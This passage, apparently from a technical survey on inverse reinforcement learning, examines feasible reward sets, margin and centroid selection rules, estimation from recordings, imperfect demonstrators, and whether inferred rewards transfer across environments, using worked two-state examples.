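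That distance can be large when an early mistake affects everything that follows. In a layered process with H steps, suppose an agent that goes wrong at step h loses m at that step and at every later one. Its total loss is then (H − h + 1)m. Hidajat constructs two processes in which the costs change by the same amount in a single entry, but the total losses differ by a factor of H − 1.

In experiments on a one-state process, the regret of a learner that kept the previous optimal policy had correlations of 1.00 with the price and 0.89 with the total movement of the costs. The theorem implies the first correlation, so it only confirms the calculation. Across all four algorithms compared, both correlations were about 0.46, so the price predicts regret well only for learners that stay on the old face. The theory also requires fixed transitions, because M changes shape when they change.

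### Rules that maximise a margin

All rewards in the interior of the expert's cone have the same optimal occupancy, so any of them is enough to reproduce the expert in the original environment. They differ in how much return each deviation loses, which matters when an agent has to give up some of the expert's behaviour, for example because of a new constraint. A selection rule must therefore fix the relative sizes of these losses. It must also fix the scale of the reward and its component in U.

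In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) restate Ng and Russell's margin rule as a convex program for rewards that depend only on the state. For each state, the program takes the smallest difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and any other action. It maximises the sum of these differences minus λ‖R‖₁, where ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. The reward must satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities, and each entry is bounded in absolute value.

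For the two-state expert, the difference is R(x) − R(y) in both states, so the program maximises

2(R(x) − R(y)) − λ(|R(x)| + |R(y)|).

With a bound of 1, the solution is R = (1, −1) if λ is below 2 and the zero reward if λ is above 2. Zhu and colleagues derive this critical value of λ for every process and recommend a λ just below it to get the simplest reward. In this example the solution changes directly from (1, −1) to zero, so the penalty never produces a reward with a single nonzero entry.

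It does if rewards can also depend on the action. Using the expert's losses as margins, their sum is

A_x + A_y = 2r(x, stay) − r(x, move) − r(y, stay).

With the same bound, the rule picks (1, −1, −1, 0) when λ is between 0 and 1, and (1, 0, 0, 0) when λ is between 1 and 2. The two deviations have losses of 5/2 and 3/2 under the first reward, and 3/2 and 1/2 under the second. So λ determines both the number of zero entries and the relative size of the two losses.

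Shaping leaves the margins unchanged, but it can change the penalty and whether a reward satisfies the bound. The absolute values of (1, 0, 0, 0) sum to 1, while those of its shaped version (2, 2, 0, −1) sum to 5. A bound of 1 also excludes the shaped version. The rule thus assumes that the reward is small and sparse in its unshaped form. Doubling the bound doubles the chosen reward without changing the critical value of λ.

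Zhu and colleagues tested the program for state rewards in a 16 × 16 grid world with five actions, where the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time. They set λ to 2 and the bound to 100, and solved the problem in 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy matched the expert's action in 94% of states. Since the constraints make every expert action optimal, the mismatches should come from ties or numerical errors. The cosine similarity is hard to interpret because adding a constant to either reward changes the similarity but not which policies are optimal.

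They also consider an expert whose goal keeps changing, like the snake in the computer game Snake, which chases one piece of food after another. A single reward fitted to the whole recording is then likely to be zero, so they divide the recording into segments and fit one reward to each, requiring optimality only in the states the expert visits during that segment.

Kim and colleagues use a different margin and also give a version for imperfect demonstrators. They choose the feasible reward that maximises r · (μE − μB), where μB is the occupancy of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the expert. Shaping doesn't affect this margin, but it affects their normalisation, which requires nonnegative rewards that sum to one. With the coin-tossing policy as the baseline, μE − μB is (1/2, −1/4, −1/4, 0), and the chosen reward is (1, 0, 0, 0).

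The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is stay/stay, the difference is (1/4, 0, −1/2, 1/4), and every reward between (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1/4, 0, 0, 3/4) has the same margin. The reward (1/4, 0, 0, 3/4) lies on the wall with move/move, so an agent trained on it might never settle at x. When the baseline differs from the expert only at y, the rule need not penalise moving away from x.

The rule from inverse optimisation chooses the feasible reward nearest to a prior guess, so it needs a meaningful guess. With Euclidean distance, adding a shaping term to the guess or multiplying the guess by a positive constant changes the chosen reward in the same way.

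### Averages over the cone

Lazzati and Metelli regard margin maximisation as a heuristic that makes sense mainly for imitation. For a new environment, they want a policy with the smallest shortfall from the optimal return, averaged over the feasible rewards. The optimal return for each reward doesn't depend on the policy chosen, and a policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy they want is optimal for the average reward, or centroid. Averaging requires a bounded set of rewards, and the choice of this set affects the result.

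A common prior is a uniform distribution over the cube of rewards with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that this makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. In their example, both actions in the second state stay there, and one of the two actions in the first state leads to the second. As γ approaches 1, the policy that stays in the first state and takes action 1 in the second is optimal when r(1, stay) ≥ r(2, action 1) ≥ r(2, action 2). This is one of six equally likely orders of the three rewards, so the policy gets 1/6 of the cube instead of 1/4, which would be an equal share among the four deterministic policies. The bias is specific to the environment, since every deterministic policy has the same expected share if the transition probabilities are also random and uniform.

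To remove the bias, they limit the values and losses instead of the rewards. Converting values and losses into rewards multiplies volumes by the determinant of I − γP_π, where P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy. In the two-state example, the determinant is 1/4 for stay/stay, 3/4 for move/move, and 1/2 for the other two. Lazzati and Metelli allow losses up to C₂ and values between −C₁k and C₁k, where k is the determinant to the power −1/|S|. For stay/stay k is 2, so the values fill a square with side 4C₁, and the volume in reward space is

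(4C₁)² · C₂² · ¼ = 4C₁²C₂².

The other three policies have the same volume.

When the expert visits every state, the values are symmetric around zero and so average to zero, while each loss averages C₂/2. The centroid therefore gives a reward of 0 to the expert's actions and −C₂/2 to all others. Adding a constant and rescaling turns these rewards into 1 and 0, which gives (1, 0, 0, 1) in the two-state example. In states the expert does not visit, the paper's algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/|A|. For example, if the process always starts at x and the expert stays there, the result is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2), the average of the centroids for the two policies that stay at x.

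If the expert is random because of an entropy bonus, the same reasoning gives log π(a | s) as the centroid. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it gives log π(a | s) minus its maximum over actions in that state. In both cases, the centroid is the feasible reward for which all state values, including any entropy bonus, are zero.

C₁ and C₂ affect only the centroid's scale. Moving the centre of the value limits from zero to some φ would add the shaping reward of φ to the centroid but leave the losses equal. The equal losses reflect an assumption that every deviation is equally bad on average. Other weights give other ratios, as the next table shows for the two-state expert.

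| Rule | Chosen reward | A_x : A_y | What fixes the component in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| margin, λ between 0 and 1 | (1, −1, −1, 0) | 1.67 | penalty and bound |
| margin, λ between 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | penalty and bound |
| gap over the coin-tossing policy | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | nonnegative rewards that sum to one |
| average of feasible normal draws | multiple of (1.21, −0.53, −0.82, 0.14) | 1.53 | mean of zero |
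| centroid of Lazzati and Metelli | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | values centred on zero |

Under all but the last of these rewards, moving away from x is the worse of the two deviations, so an agent that could avoid only one would avoid that one. The expert's behaviour provides no evidence for or against this ranking.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their centroids in a 10 × 10 grid world where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment each move takes the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs a constraint closes off certain cells. The observer knows the expert's policy exactly in every cell the expert visits. The deterministic expert, which moves right for a few steps and stops, has a discount factor of γ = 0.7, and the new discount factors are 0.7 and 0.95. The randomising expert has γ = 0.9, and the new discount factors are 0.7 and 0.99.

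The policy that is optimal for the centroid behaves similarly to a mimic, the policy whose occupancy measure in the new environment is closest to the expert's in the old one. Both tend to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert took them. The mimic gives more weight to cells the expert visited often, while the centroid treats all visited cells alike.

The comparison is visual and does not measure return under a true reward, so it shows how the centroid generalises but not whether the expert would want the result. Repeating the expert's actions is correct if the expert liked pressing the right arrow. But if the expert wanted to reach the cell where it stopped, it would now have to press the left arrow, which the centroid gives zero reward in every cell the expert visited.

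## What happens when the expert's occupancy or the transitions are estimated?

The earlier sections assumed that the observer knows the expert's occupancy measure, the transition probabilities and μ0 exactly. In practice, the observer often has to estimate them from a limited number of recordings. Small errors in the transitions change the cone gradually, but even a tiny error in the expert's occupancy can remove almost all of the cone.

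### A small step into a different cone

Take the two-state expert's occupancy, (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4), and move it 1% of the way towards that of move/move, (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The result is (0.7425, 0.005, 0, 0.2525), the occupancy of an agent that moves away from x on about 0.7% of its visits there. This point lies on the edge between the two policies, so the loss from moving at x must be zero:

3r(x, stay) = 2r(x, move) + r(y, move).

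The reward (1, 0, 0, 0) violates this equation, since 3 ≠ 0, so the exact cone excludes it. Yet the agent's normalised return under this reward is 0.7425, only 0.0075 below the expert's.

A step of one millionth would lead to the same cone. We can measure the jump with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. We keep all reward entries between −1 and 1 and define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference in any entry. The two cones are then at distance 1, because every reward in the smaller cone is at least 1 away from (1, −1, −1, −1). This is the largest possible distance between any two cones, because every cone contains the zero reward, which is within 1 of every reward.

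This jump occurs when the expert occasionally takes an action by mistake or a sensor misreads an action. Accurate recordings of a deterministic expert cannot cause it, because they never show a second action in the same state. The opposite error, an estimated cone that is too large, occurs when the recordings miss an action that the expert deliberately takes. An action taken on 1% of visits to a state has a 5% chance of not appearing in 298 visits.

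Metelli and colleagues (2023) bound the Hausdorff distance between the feasible sets of two similar problems with a fixed number of steps. Error in the transition probabilities adds to the bound roughly in proportion to its size. The policy matters only through which actions the expert ever takes, so a single misrecorded action has a large effect, however rare it is.

Even small errors in the transitions can cause the feasible reward set to jump if the observer restricts the form of the reward. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert's action leads to s₊ with probability slightly above 1/2 and otherwise to s₋, while the alternative leads to each with probability 1/2. The expert's choice is optimal only if the reward at s₊ is at least as high as at s₋. If the estimated probability is slightly below 1/2, this inequality reverses. When rewards can also depend on the action,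 a small change to the action's reward compensates for the error. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps when rewards must be the same at every step, and when they must leave a minimum margin between optimal and other actions. With a minimum margin, the estimated set can even be empty.

### Visit frequencies that no policy can produce

The simplest way to estimate the expert's occupancy is to average its discounted visit counts over the recordings. Suppose that, of ten long recordings of the two-state expert, four happen to start at x and six at y. The average is (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3). If both starting states are equally likely, the left-hand side of the flow constraint at x should be 1/4, but it is ½ · 0.7 − ½ · 0.3 = 0.2. The estimate therefore lies outside M, and no policy has this occupancy. Random transitions and short recordings cause similar errors. With γ = 0.95, a 40-step recording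 leaves out 13% of the discounted weight.

When the estimated occupancy lies outside M, shaping rewards can affect how far the expert appears to be from optimal. The shaping reward (1, 2, 0, −1) gives every policy a normalised return of 1/2, but its inner product with the estimate is 0.4. The expert therefore appears to fall 0.1 short of the optimal return, even though every policy is optimal under this reward. Multiplying the reward by ten raises the apparent shortfall to 1.

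Replacing the estimate with the nearest point of M restores flow conservation, but that point can give positive weight to actions the expert never took. Here it is about (0.707, 0.029, 0, 0.264), and the action is moving at x. The normal cone at that point excludes the reward (1, 0, 0, 0).

It is safer to recover the policy first, by dividing each entry of the estimate by the total for its state, and then calculate that policy's occupancy from μ0 and the transitions. Actions with no recorded visits keep a frequency of zero, and in the example the resulting occupancy is exactly (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4). This method requires the transitions, which the observer may also have to estimate. Other methods relax the flow constraints or allow the expert to be slightly suboptimal.

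### Allowing a small loss

The relaxed set with tolerance ε contains the rewards under which the expert's normalised return is at most ε below the optimum. The membership test for the exact cone carries over with ε in place of zero, so a reward r belongs to the relaxed set exactly when some vector v satisfies

(E − γP)v ≥ r and (1 − γ) μ0 · v − r · μE ≤ ε.

The observer can therefore search this set by linear programming too.

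Unlike the exact cone, the relaxed set tolerates small errors in the occupancy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated entries of μE still sum to one, and their absolute errors sum to d, then the expert's return changes by at most d/2. A reward that fits the true occupancy therefore belongs to the relaxed set at the estimate with ε = d/2. For the 1% step, d is 0.015, so a tolerance of 0.0075 is just enough to bring (1, 0, 0, 0) back into the set.

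Multiplying a reward by a small enough number brings any expert within ε of the optimum, so the relaxed set is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed. The relaxed set also needs more comparisons between policies than the exact cone. For the two-state expert it is

A_x ≥ −2ε, A_y ≥ −2ε and A_x + 3A_y ≥ −4ε,

where A_x and A_y are the losses from moving at x and staying at y. The third inequality comes from move/stay, at the opposite corner of M, and was redundant when ε was zero. If both losses equal −2ε, each neighbouring policy is better than the expert by only ε, but move/stay is better by 2ε. The linear program takes such distant policies into account without listing them.

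### How many samples does the whole set require?

Metelli and colleagues calculate how many samples an observer needs to estimate the whole feasible set, defined by optimality from every state. The process has H steps and no discounting, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer can choose any state, action and step and see a random next state and the expert's action. The estimated set must be within Hausdorff distance ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the transitions can vary from step to step, the necessary number of samples grows as

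H³|S||A|/ε² · (log(1/δ) + |S|).

If the transitions are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². Sampling every combination of state, action and step equally often achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors. The main results assume that the observer knows the expert's policy, so the samples are used only to estimate the transitions.

The extra |S| in the brackets comes from estimating the whole set at once. For one fixed reward, the observer only needs to estimate the average value of the next state, but covering every feasible reward requires learning the whole distribution over next states. In the proof, each action that the expert avoids makes half of the next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with |S|, and the observer must find the right one. An analysis from 2021 compared single reference rewards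 instead, and its rate has no extra |S|.

The lower bound and the guarantee for uniform sampling match in rate, but their actual values are far apart. With 12 steps, 20 states, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 39,000 samples, while the guarantee requires more than ten billion. An error of ε in the reward can grow to an error of order Hε in the return of a policy trained on that reward.

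### Bracketing the set from fixed recordings

Most observers cannot choose which states to sample. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues assume two fixed datasets, one from a deterministic expert and one from a second agent that takes the expert's actions but may also try others. They require the expert to be optimal only when starting from μ0. If neither agent ever takes a particular action in a particular state, the transition probabilities for that state and action remain unknown even with unlimited data, and the feasible set may depend on them.

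They therefore estimate an inner set of rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition law consistent with the recordings, and an outer set of rewards that do so under at least one. The true set lies between them, and no tighter bounds are possible with such data.

Suppose the two-state process always starts at x and the observer sees only the expert staying there. The observer doesn't know where moving leads or what happens at y.

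| Reward | Truly feasible? | In the inner set? | In the outer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 1.2, 0, 0) | yes | no | yes |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | no | no | yes |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | no | no | no |

The second reward is higher for moving than for staying. It is feasible because moving takes the agent to y, where it gets no reward. But if moving led back to x, the agent could collect 1.2 at every step, so the inner set must exclude this reward. With recordings of the expert alone, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative in the states the expert visits. Lazzati and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because it rules out any reward under which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later gain. A single recording of another agent moving from x to y would add (1, 1.2, 0, 0) to the inner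 set.

IRLO, the simpler of their two algorithms, inserts the estimated policy and transitions into the definitions of the inner and outer sets. The necessary number of recordings of the second agent grows as

H³Z log(1/δ)/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S_max),

plus a term for seeing every relevant action at least once. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step that the second agent can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. Here ε is a Hausdorff distance based on average differences between rewards, weighted by how often the second agent visits each pair; for pairs it never visits, the largest difference counts. The differences are also divided by the largest absolute entry in either reward, so rewards need not be bounded. The number of expert recordings does not depend on ε, because one visit to a state is enough to reveal a deterministic expert's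 action there.

With finite data, IRLO's inner set may include infeasible rewards, and its outer set may leave out feasible ones. The other algorithm, PIRLO, avoids both errors with high probability by considering every transition law within a confidence region around the estimate, which shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer set. This adds a term to the number of recordings needed. The term grows as H⁶/ε² and is inversely proportional to the second agent's lowest visit frequency among the combinations of state, action and step that the expert uses. Both algorithms can test a given reward in polynomial time, so PIRLO can check another method's output by classifying the reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of highway driving.

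### A linear program for expert recordings alone

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the feasible reward set from only N recordings of the expert. The method describes each occupancy measure by its ratio to the expert's, w(s, a) = μ(s, a)/μE(s, a), so the expert has ratio 1 at every state-action pair it visits. Sampling errors can make the expert violate the estimated flow constraints, so the method replaces these equations with inequalities that allow a small imbalance. The estimated set contains the rewards for which the expert comes within a chosen tolerance of the maximum of this relaxed linear program. The set is convex, and human preferences between recordings can be added as further linear inequalities.

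For every reward in this set, their main theorem bounds how far the expert's return can fall below that of any policy whose ratios are at most B. The bound is of order B√(|S||A|/N), plus the chosen tolerance and a term that shrinks as the recordings get longer.

The theorem as printed is too broad because it sets w to zero wherever the expert's frequency is zero, and so ignores visits to those state-action pairs. In the two-state example, even with perfect data, the program has no constraints for moving at x or staying at y and gives both a reward of zero. The estimated set then contains (−1, 0, 0, −1), which gives the expert a normalised return of −1 and move/stay a return of 0. The guarantee holds for competitors that use only pairs the expert uses. If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, the only such competitor is the expert itself, so the guarantee is useful mainly for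 experts that randomise.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues drops the assumption that any of the recorded agents is optimal. There are K demonstrators with occupancies μₖ, and for each the observer declares a bound εₖ on its shortfall under the true reward. The joint feasible set is the intersection of the K relaxed sets. A reward r, with nonnegative entries that sum to one, belongs to it if a single vector v satisfies

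(E − γP)v ≥ r and (1 − γ) μ0 · v − r · μₖ ≤ εₖ for every k.

All demonstrators can share one v because the lowest ceiling depends only on the reward. If every declared bound is valid, the true reward is in the intersection.

A new demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it, and Theorem 3.5 gives a condition under which the set must shrink. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and suppose the new demonstrator spends a share α of its discounted time outside Z. If its declared bound is below α/|Z|, the set shrinks, because it loses the reward that equals 1/|Z| on Z and 0 elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal for this reward, but the new one falls short by α/|Z|. For example, if stay/stay came first, the reward is (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). The stay/move expert spends a quarter of its time moving at y, so it falls short by 1/8, and adding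 it with a declared bound below 1/8 removes the reward.

The aim is to recover the feasible set of an optimal expert that the observer never sees. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining gap by the largest shortfall of this expert under any reward in the joint set. By Theorem 3.6, the gap is at most

‖μ − μE‖₁ + ε

for any weighted average μ of the demonstrators' occupancies, where ε is the same average of their bounds and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The average demonstrator falls short by at most ε, and switching from it to the expert changes the return by at most the distance between them. A single demonstrator at the 1% step, with a bound of 0.0075, leaves a gap of at most 0.015 + 0.0075 = 0.0225. If the expert is at a vertex, an average can be close to it only if at least one demonstrator is close too.

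Theorem 3.7 is meant to cover demonstrators that are all far from the expert but together cover enough situations. For every reward r̃ under which the expert falls short by more than δ, it requires a demonstrator and a reward r′ in the expert's cone such that

- the demonstrator's shortfall under r′ is within δ of its declared bound
- the expert's lead over that demonstrator is larger under r̃ than under r′.

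Under r̃, the demonstrator then falls short by more than its bound, so the joint set excludes r̃ and the gap is at most δ.

For a deterministic expert, this condition cannot hold when δ is small. If r̃ rewards only an action that the expert could take but never does, the expert's return is zero, so it does not exceed the return of any other policy. Under r′ the expert is optimal, so its lead in return over any other policy is at least zero. Replacing r′ with r̃ therefore cannot increase that lead.

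Coverage alone also cannot close the gap completely while every declared bound is positive. Let ε be the smallest declared bound, r̃ any admissible reward, and c a constant reward. In the mixture εr̃ + (1 − ε)c, the constant part does not affect shortfalls, so every demonstrator falls short by at most ε and the mixture belongs to the joint set. The expert's shortfall under the mixture is ε times its shortfall under r̃. For the two-state expert and r̃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), this is 0.75ε.

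The paper's experiments suggest that broader coverage still helps in practice. The first experiment used a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals that move an agent to another cell. Demonstrators knew how to use some portals and ignored the others. Each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last in one set-up, and a different single portal in the other. The observer had 100 recordings of each demonstrator, each 40 steps long. It declared a bound of 0.1 for each demonstrator and chose the reward with the largest margin over a baseline policy. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the chosen reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

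| What each new demonstrator knows | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| one more portal | joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| one more portal | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| a different portal | joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| a different portal | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator has a different portal, none improves on the others, and maximum entropy gains almost nothing from the added recordings. These figures are for one chosen reward, so the margin rule may explain part of the improvement. With bounds of 0.1, the joint set still contains worse rewards.

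The second experiment trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a series of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing. The experiment tests whether the scores rank solutions correctly, but not whether a model trained on them would solve the problems.

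They also show that learning from rankings can fail even with an optimal demonstrator in the data. In a process with one state and three actions, the best demonstrator always takes the first action, two others mostly take the second, and the worst takes the third. If the data contain only comparisons with the worst demonstrator, the preferred demonstrator mostly takes the second action in two of the three comparisons. A standard ranking model then gives that action all the reward. The joint feasible set avoids this error because it contains only rewards under which the best demonstrator has a shortfall of zero.

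A declared bound that is too small can exclude the true reward, and one that is too large adds little information. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large bounds and lowering them while monitoring performance on separate data.

### Scoring rewards instead of estimating the set

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues argue that the feasible set is the wrong target when there are many states. Reinforcement learning can handle large state spaces if rewards and transitions are linear functions of a few known features, but they prove that this structure is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently when the expert's policy is unknown.

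Their proof uses a one-step process with |S| states and two actions. The first action has the same reward θ in every state, with θ between −1 and 1, and the second has reward zero. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ ≥ 0 is feasible. If it takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to query the expert in every state, although the reward has only one unknown number.

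This is another form of the discontinuity from the start of the section. If each state is equally likely to come first, an expert that deviates in one state has a shortfall of only θ/|S|. Lazzati and colleagues extend the theorem to experts with a known limit U on their shortfall, but the difficulty is then much smaller. With 1,000 states and U = 0.1, the feasible values of θ range from −0.1 to 1 for one expert and from about −0.1001 to 1 for the other. An observer who accepts an error of 0.001 does not need to tell the two experts apart. Unless the required accuracy becomes finer as the number of states grows, this example therefore does not show that relaxed sets require many queries.

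They propose instead to score each reward by the expert's shortfall under it. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The rewards (0.99, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for the muffin, cake and soup both make the cake optimal, so the feasible set excludes both. But the expert's shortfall is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so the first describes the expert much better.

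Their algorithm CATY-IRL first explores the environment without a reward, to learn enough about the transitions to estimate the optimal return for any reward. Given a reward, it subtracts the average return in the expert's recordings from this optimum and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. If every estimate is within ε of the true shortfall, a threshold of Δ + ε accepts all rewards with a shortfall of at most Δ and none with a shortfall above Δ + 2ε. With d features, the number of exploration episodes grows as

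H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)),

whatever the number of states. Without such features, the rate is H³|S||A|/ε² · (|S| + log(1/δ)), the same as for estimating the feasible set by querying states directly, although the errors are in returns instead of rewards.

The score depends on the scale of the reward. The rewards (0, 0.01, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) both have a score of 0.01, although the first ranks the three foods the same way as (0, 1, 0). Dividing each shortfall by the difference between the best and worst possible returns would correct this, giving 0.01 for (0.99, 1, 0) and 1 for the other two. The corrected score is undefined for rewards that give every policy the same return.

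## Do rewards from the cone carry over to another environment?

Observers often infer a reward, rather than copy the expert's policy, because they want to use the reward in another environment. But the cone contains the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal under one transition law, and both U and the losses depend on the transitions. Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment can therefore have different optimal policies in another, even if the expert visited every state.

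### When moves start to fail

Suppose that moving in the two-state process succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Everything else stays the same. The expert still stays at x and moves at y, so V(x) is 2r(x, stay) as before. At y it may now need several attempts:

V(y) = r(y, move) + ½(½V(x) + ½V(y)),

which gives V(y) = (2r(x, stay) + 4r(y, move))/3. Requiring both losses to be nonnegative gives the new cone:

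4r(x, stay) ≥ 3r(x, move) + r(y, move)

r(x, stay) + 2r(y, move) ≥ 3r(y, stay).

The shaping rewards change too. They are now

φ(x) · (1/2, 3/4, 0, −1/4) + φ(y) · (0, −1/4, 1/2, 3/4).

In the first environment, shaping the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) with φ = (4, 0) adds (2, 4, 0, −2) and gives (3, 4, 0, −2). The expert is still optimal there, since 9 ≥ 6 and 1 ≥ 0. In the second environment, the first inequality holds (12 ≥ 10) but the second fails (−1 < 0), so the expert is not optimal.

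The shaping term subtracts 2 for each attempt to move from y and adds 2 for each step spent staying at x. If moves always work, the added rewards at x have a discounted sum of 4 on arrival, or 2 when discounted back to the time of the move, so they exactly offset the subtraction. If moves can fail, the agent may lose 2 several times and reach x later. The expert's value at y under (3, 4, 0, −2) is then −2/3, while staying at y forever gives 0, so an agent trained on this reward would never leave y. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0), that agent's return from y is 0, while the expert's is 2/3.

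A smaller change to the transitions would leave the expert optimal here. If moves succeed with probability p and the potential is (c, 0) with c ≥ 0, the expert remains optimal as long as c ≤ 2p/(1 − p). For c = 4, this requires p ≥ 2/3. But even at p = 0.99, any c above 198 changes the optimal policy. The bound is finite for every p < 1, so whenever moves can fail, some shaped version of the reward changes the optimal policy.

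The problem arises because r(s, a) contains an average over the old transitions. A designer can avoid it by attaching the shaping reward φ(s) − γφ(s′) to each transition. A failed move at y then gets a shaping reward of 0, the average for (y, move) becomes −1 instead of −2, and the shaping is harmless in both environments. But an observer who infers rewards for transitions learns nothing from the first environment about the reward for a failed move, which applies half the time in the second.

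### Watching the expert in both environments

If the expert behaves the same way in both environments, its reward must satisfy all four inequalities, so it lies in the intersection of the two cones. None of the four is redundant, because the first environment limits the rewards of the two unused actions more tightly when r(y, move) is greater than r(x, stay), and the second does when r(y, move) is smaller.

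The intersection has fewer free directions than either cone. A reward that belongs to both shaping subspaces must have the same potential in each, because staying has the same shaping reward in both environments. For moving at x, we then need

φ(x) − ½φ(y) = ¾φ(x) − ¼φ(y),

and so φ(x) = φ(y). Only the constants remain.

This does not mean the observer now knows the reward. The next table gives the optimal policy for each of four rewards, with the action at x listed first. In the third environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" keeps it in place.

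| Reward | Moves always work | Moves work half the time | Effects exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | stay/move | stay/move | stay/stay |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | stay/move | stay/move | move/stay |
| (0, −1, −1, 0) | stay/move | stay/move | stay/move |
| (3, 4, 0, −2) | stay/move | stay/stay | move/stay |

The shaped reward in the last row does not fit the expert in the second environment. The other three rewards, which are the three motives from the first section, fit the expert in both environments but lead to three different policies in the third.

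### Experts with an entropy bonus

Most identification theorems concern experts who maximize entropy as well as reward. Such an expert's feasible set in one environment is a shifted copy of the shaping subspace U. If experts in two environments have the same reward, the observer can identify it up to adding a vector that lies in both environments' shaping subspaces.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the only shared directions are the constants. They prove that the policies of two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward, one in each environment, then determine that reward up to a constant. The observer must know both policies exactly, as well as the transitions, the discount factors and the weight β of the entropy bonus.

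In the two-state example, the bonus lets the observer tell two rewards apart once half the moves fail. With β = 1 and moves that always work, the rewards (2.77, 2.77, 0, 0) and (0, −1.39, −1.39, 0) both lead the expert to stay at x and move at y, each with probability 4/5. When half the moves fail, the second reward still gives 4/5, but the first gives only 0.72 because the expert's choice has less influence on where it ends up. Without the bonus, an expert maximising return would stay at x and move at y under both rewards in both environments.

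Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test on a matrix. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank [E − γ₁P₁, E − γ₂P₂] = 2|S| − 1.

Each block has rank |S|, and each dimension the two subspaces share lowers the total rank by one. Both subspaces always contain the constants, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum.

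The two environments may also have the same transitions and differ only in the discount factor. The test is then whether the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked vertically, have rank |S| − 1. In the two-state process, the matrix for staying minus the matrix for moving has rank 1, as required, so two experts with different discount factors would be enough.

Even a single expert can be enough if the process has a fixed number of steps. Cao and colleagues show this for a reward that is the same at every step and a known final reward, under conditions on how much of the process the agent can reach and influence. For the two-state process with a start at x, two steps suffice. At the last step, only the current reward and the known final reward matter, so the action probabilities reveal how the rewards within each state compare. The action probabilities at the first step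 then reveal how the rewards compare between the two states.

Some ambiguities remain however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues consider processes in which part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything else. Because nothing an agent does affects the weather, a reward for sunshine gives every policy the same return in each such environment, and observing the agent's behaviour cannot reveal whether it enjoys sunshine.

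For the same reason, an observer may not need to know this part of the reward. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which every reward that fits two experts produces the optimal policy in a third environment. The condition is an equation between ranks, and it holds exactly when the third shaping subspace contains every direction that the first two share. They tested this in a grid world with 400 states, where wind pushes the agent and the wind's direction is part of the state. Four experts under different wind distributions were not enough to identify the reward, but the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a new distribution.

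Suppose the penalty is strictly convex and, like negative entropy, infinitely steep at the border of M. Then all feasible rewards lead to the same behaviour under every transition law in a neighbourhood of the original one, and under all limits on the agent's costs, if and only if they differ from the true reward by constants alone (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Theorem 4.12). The "if" direction holds because constants never affect behaviour. For the "only if" direction, a reward that transfers to a new transition law must differ from the true one by an element of that law's shaping subspace, so it is enough to find two transition laws in the neighbourhood whose subspaces share only the constants.

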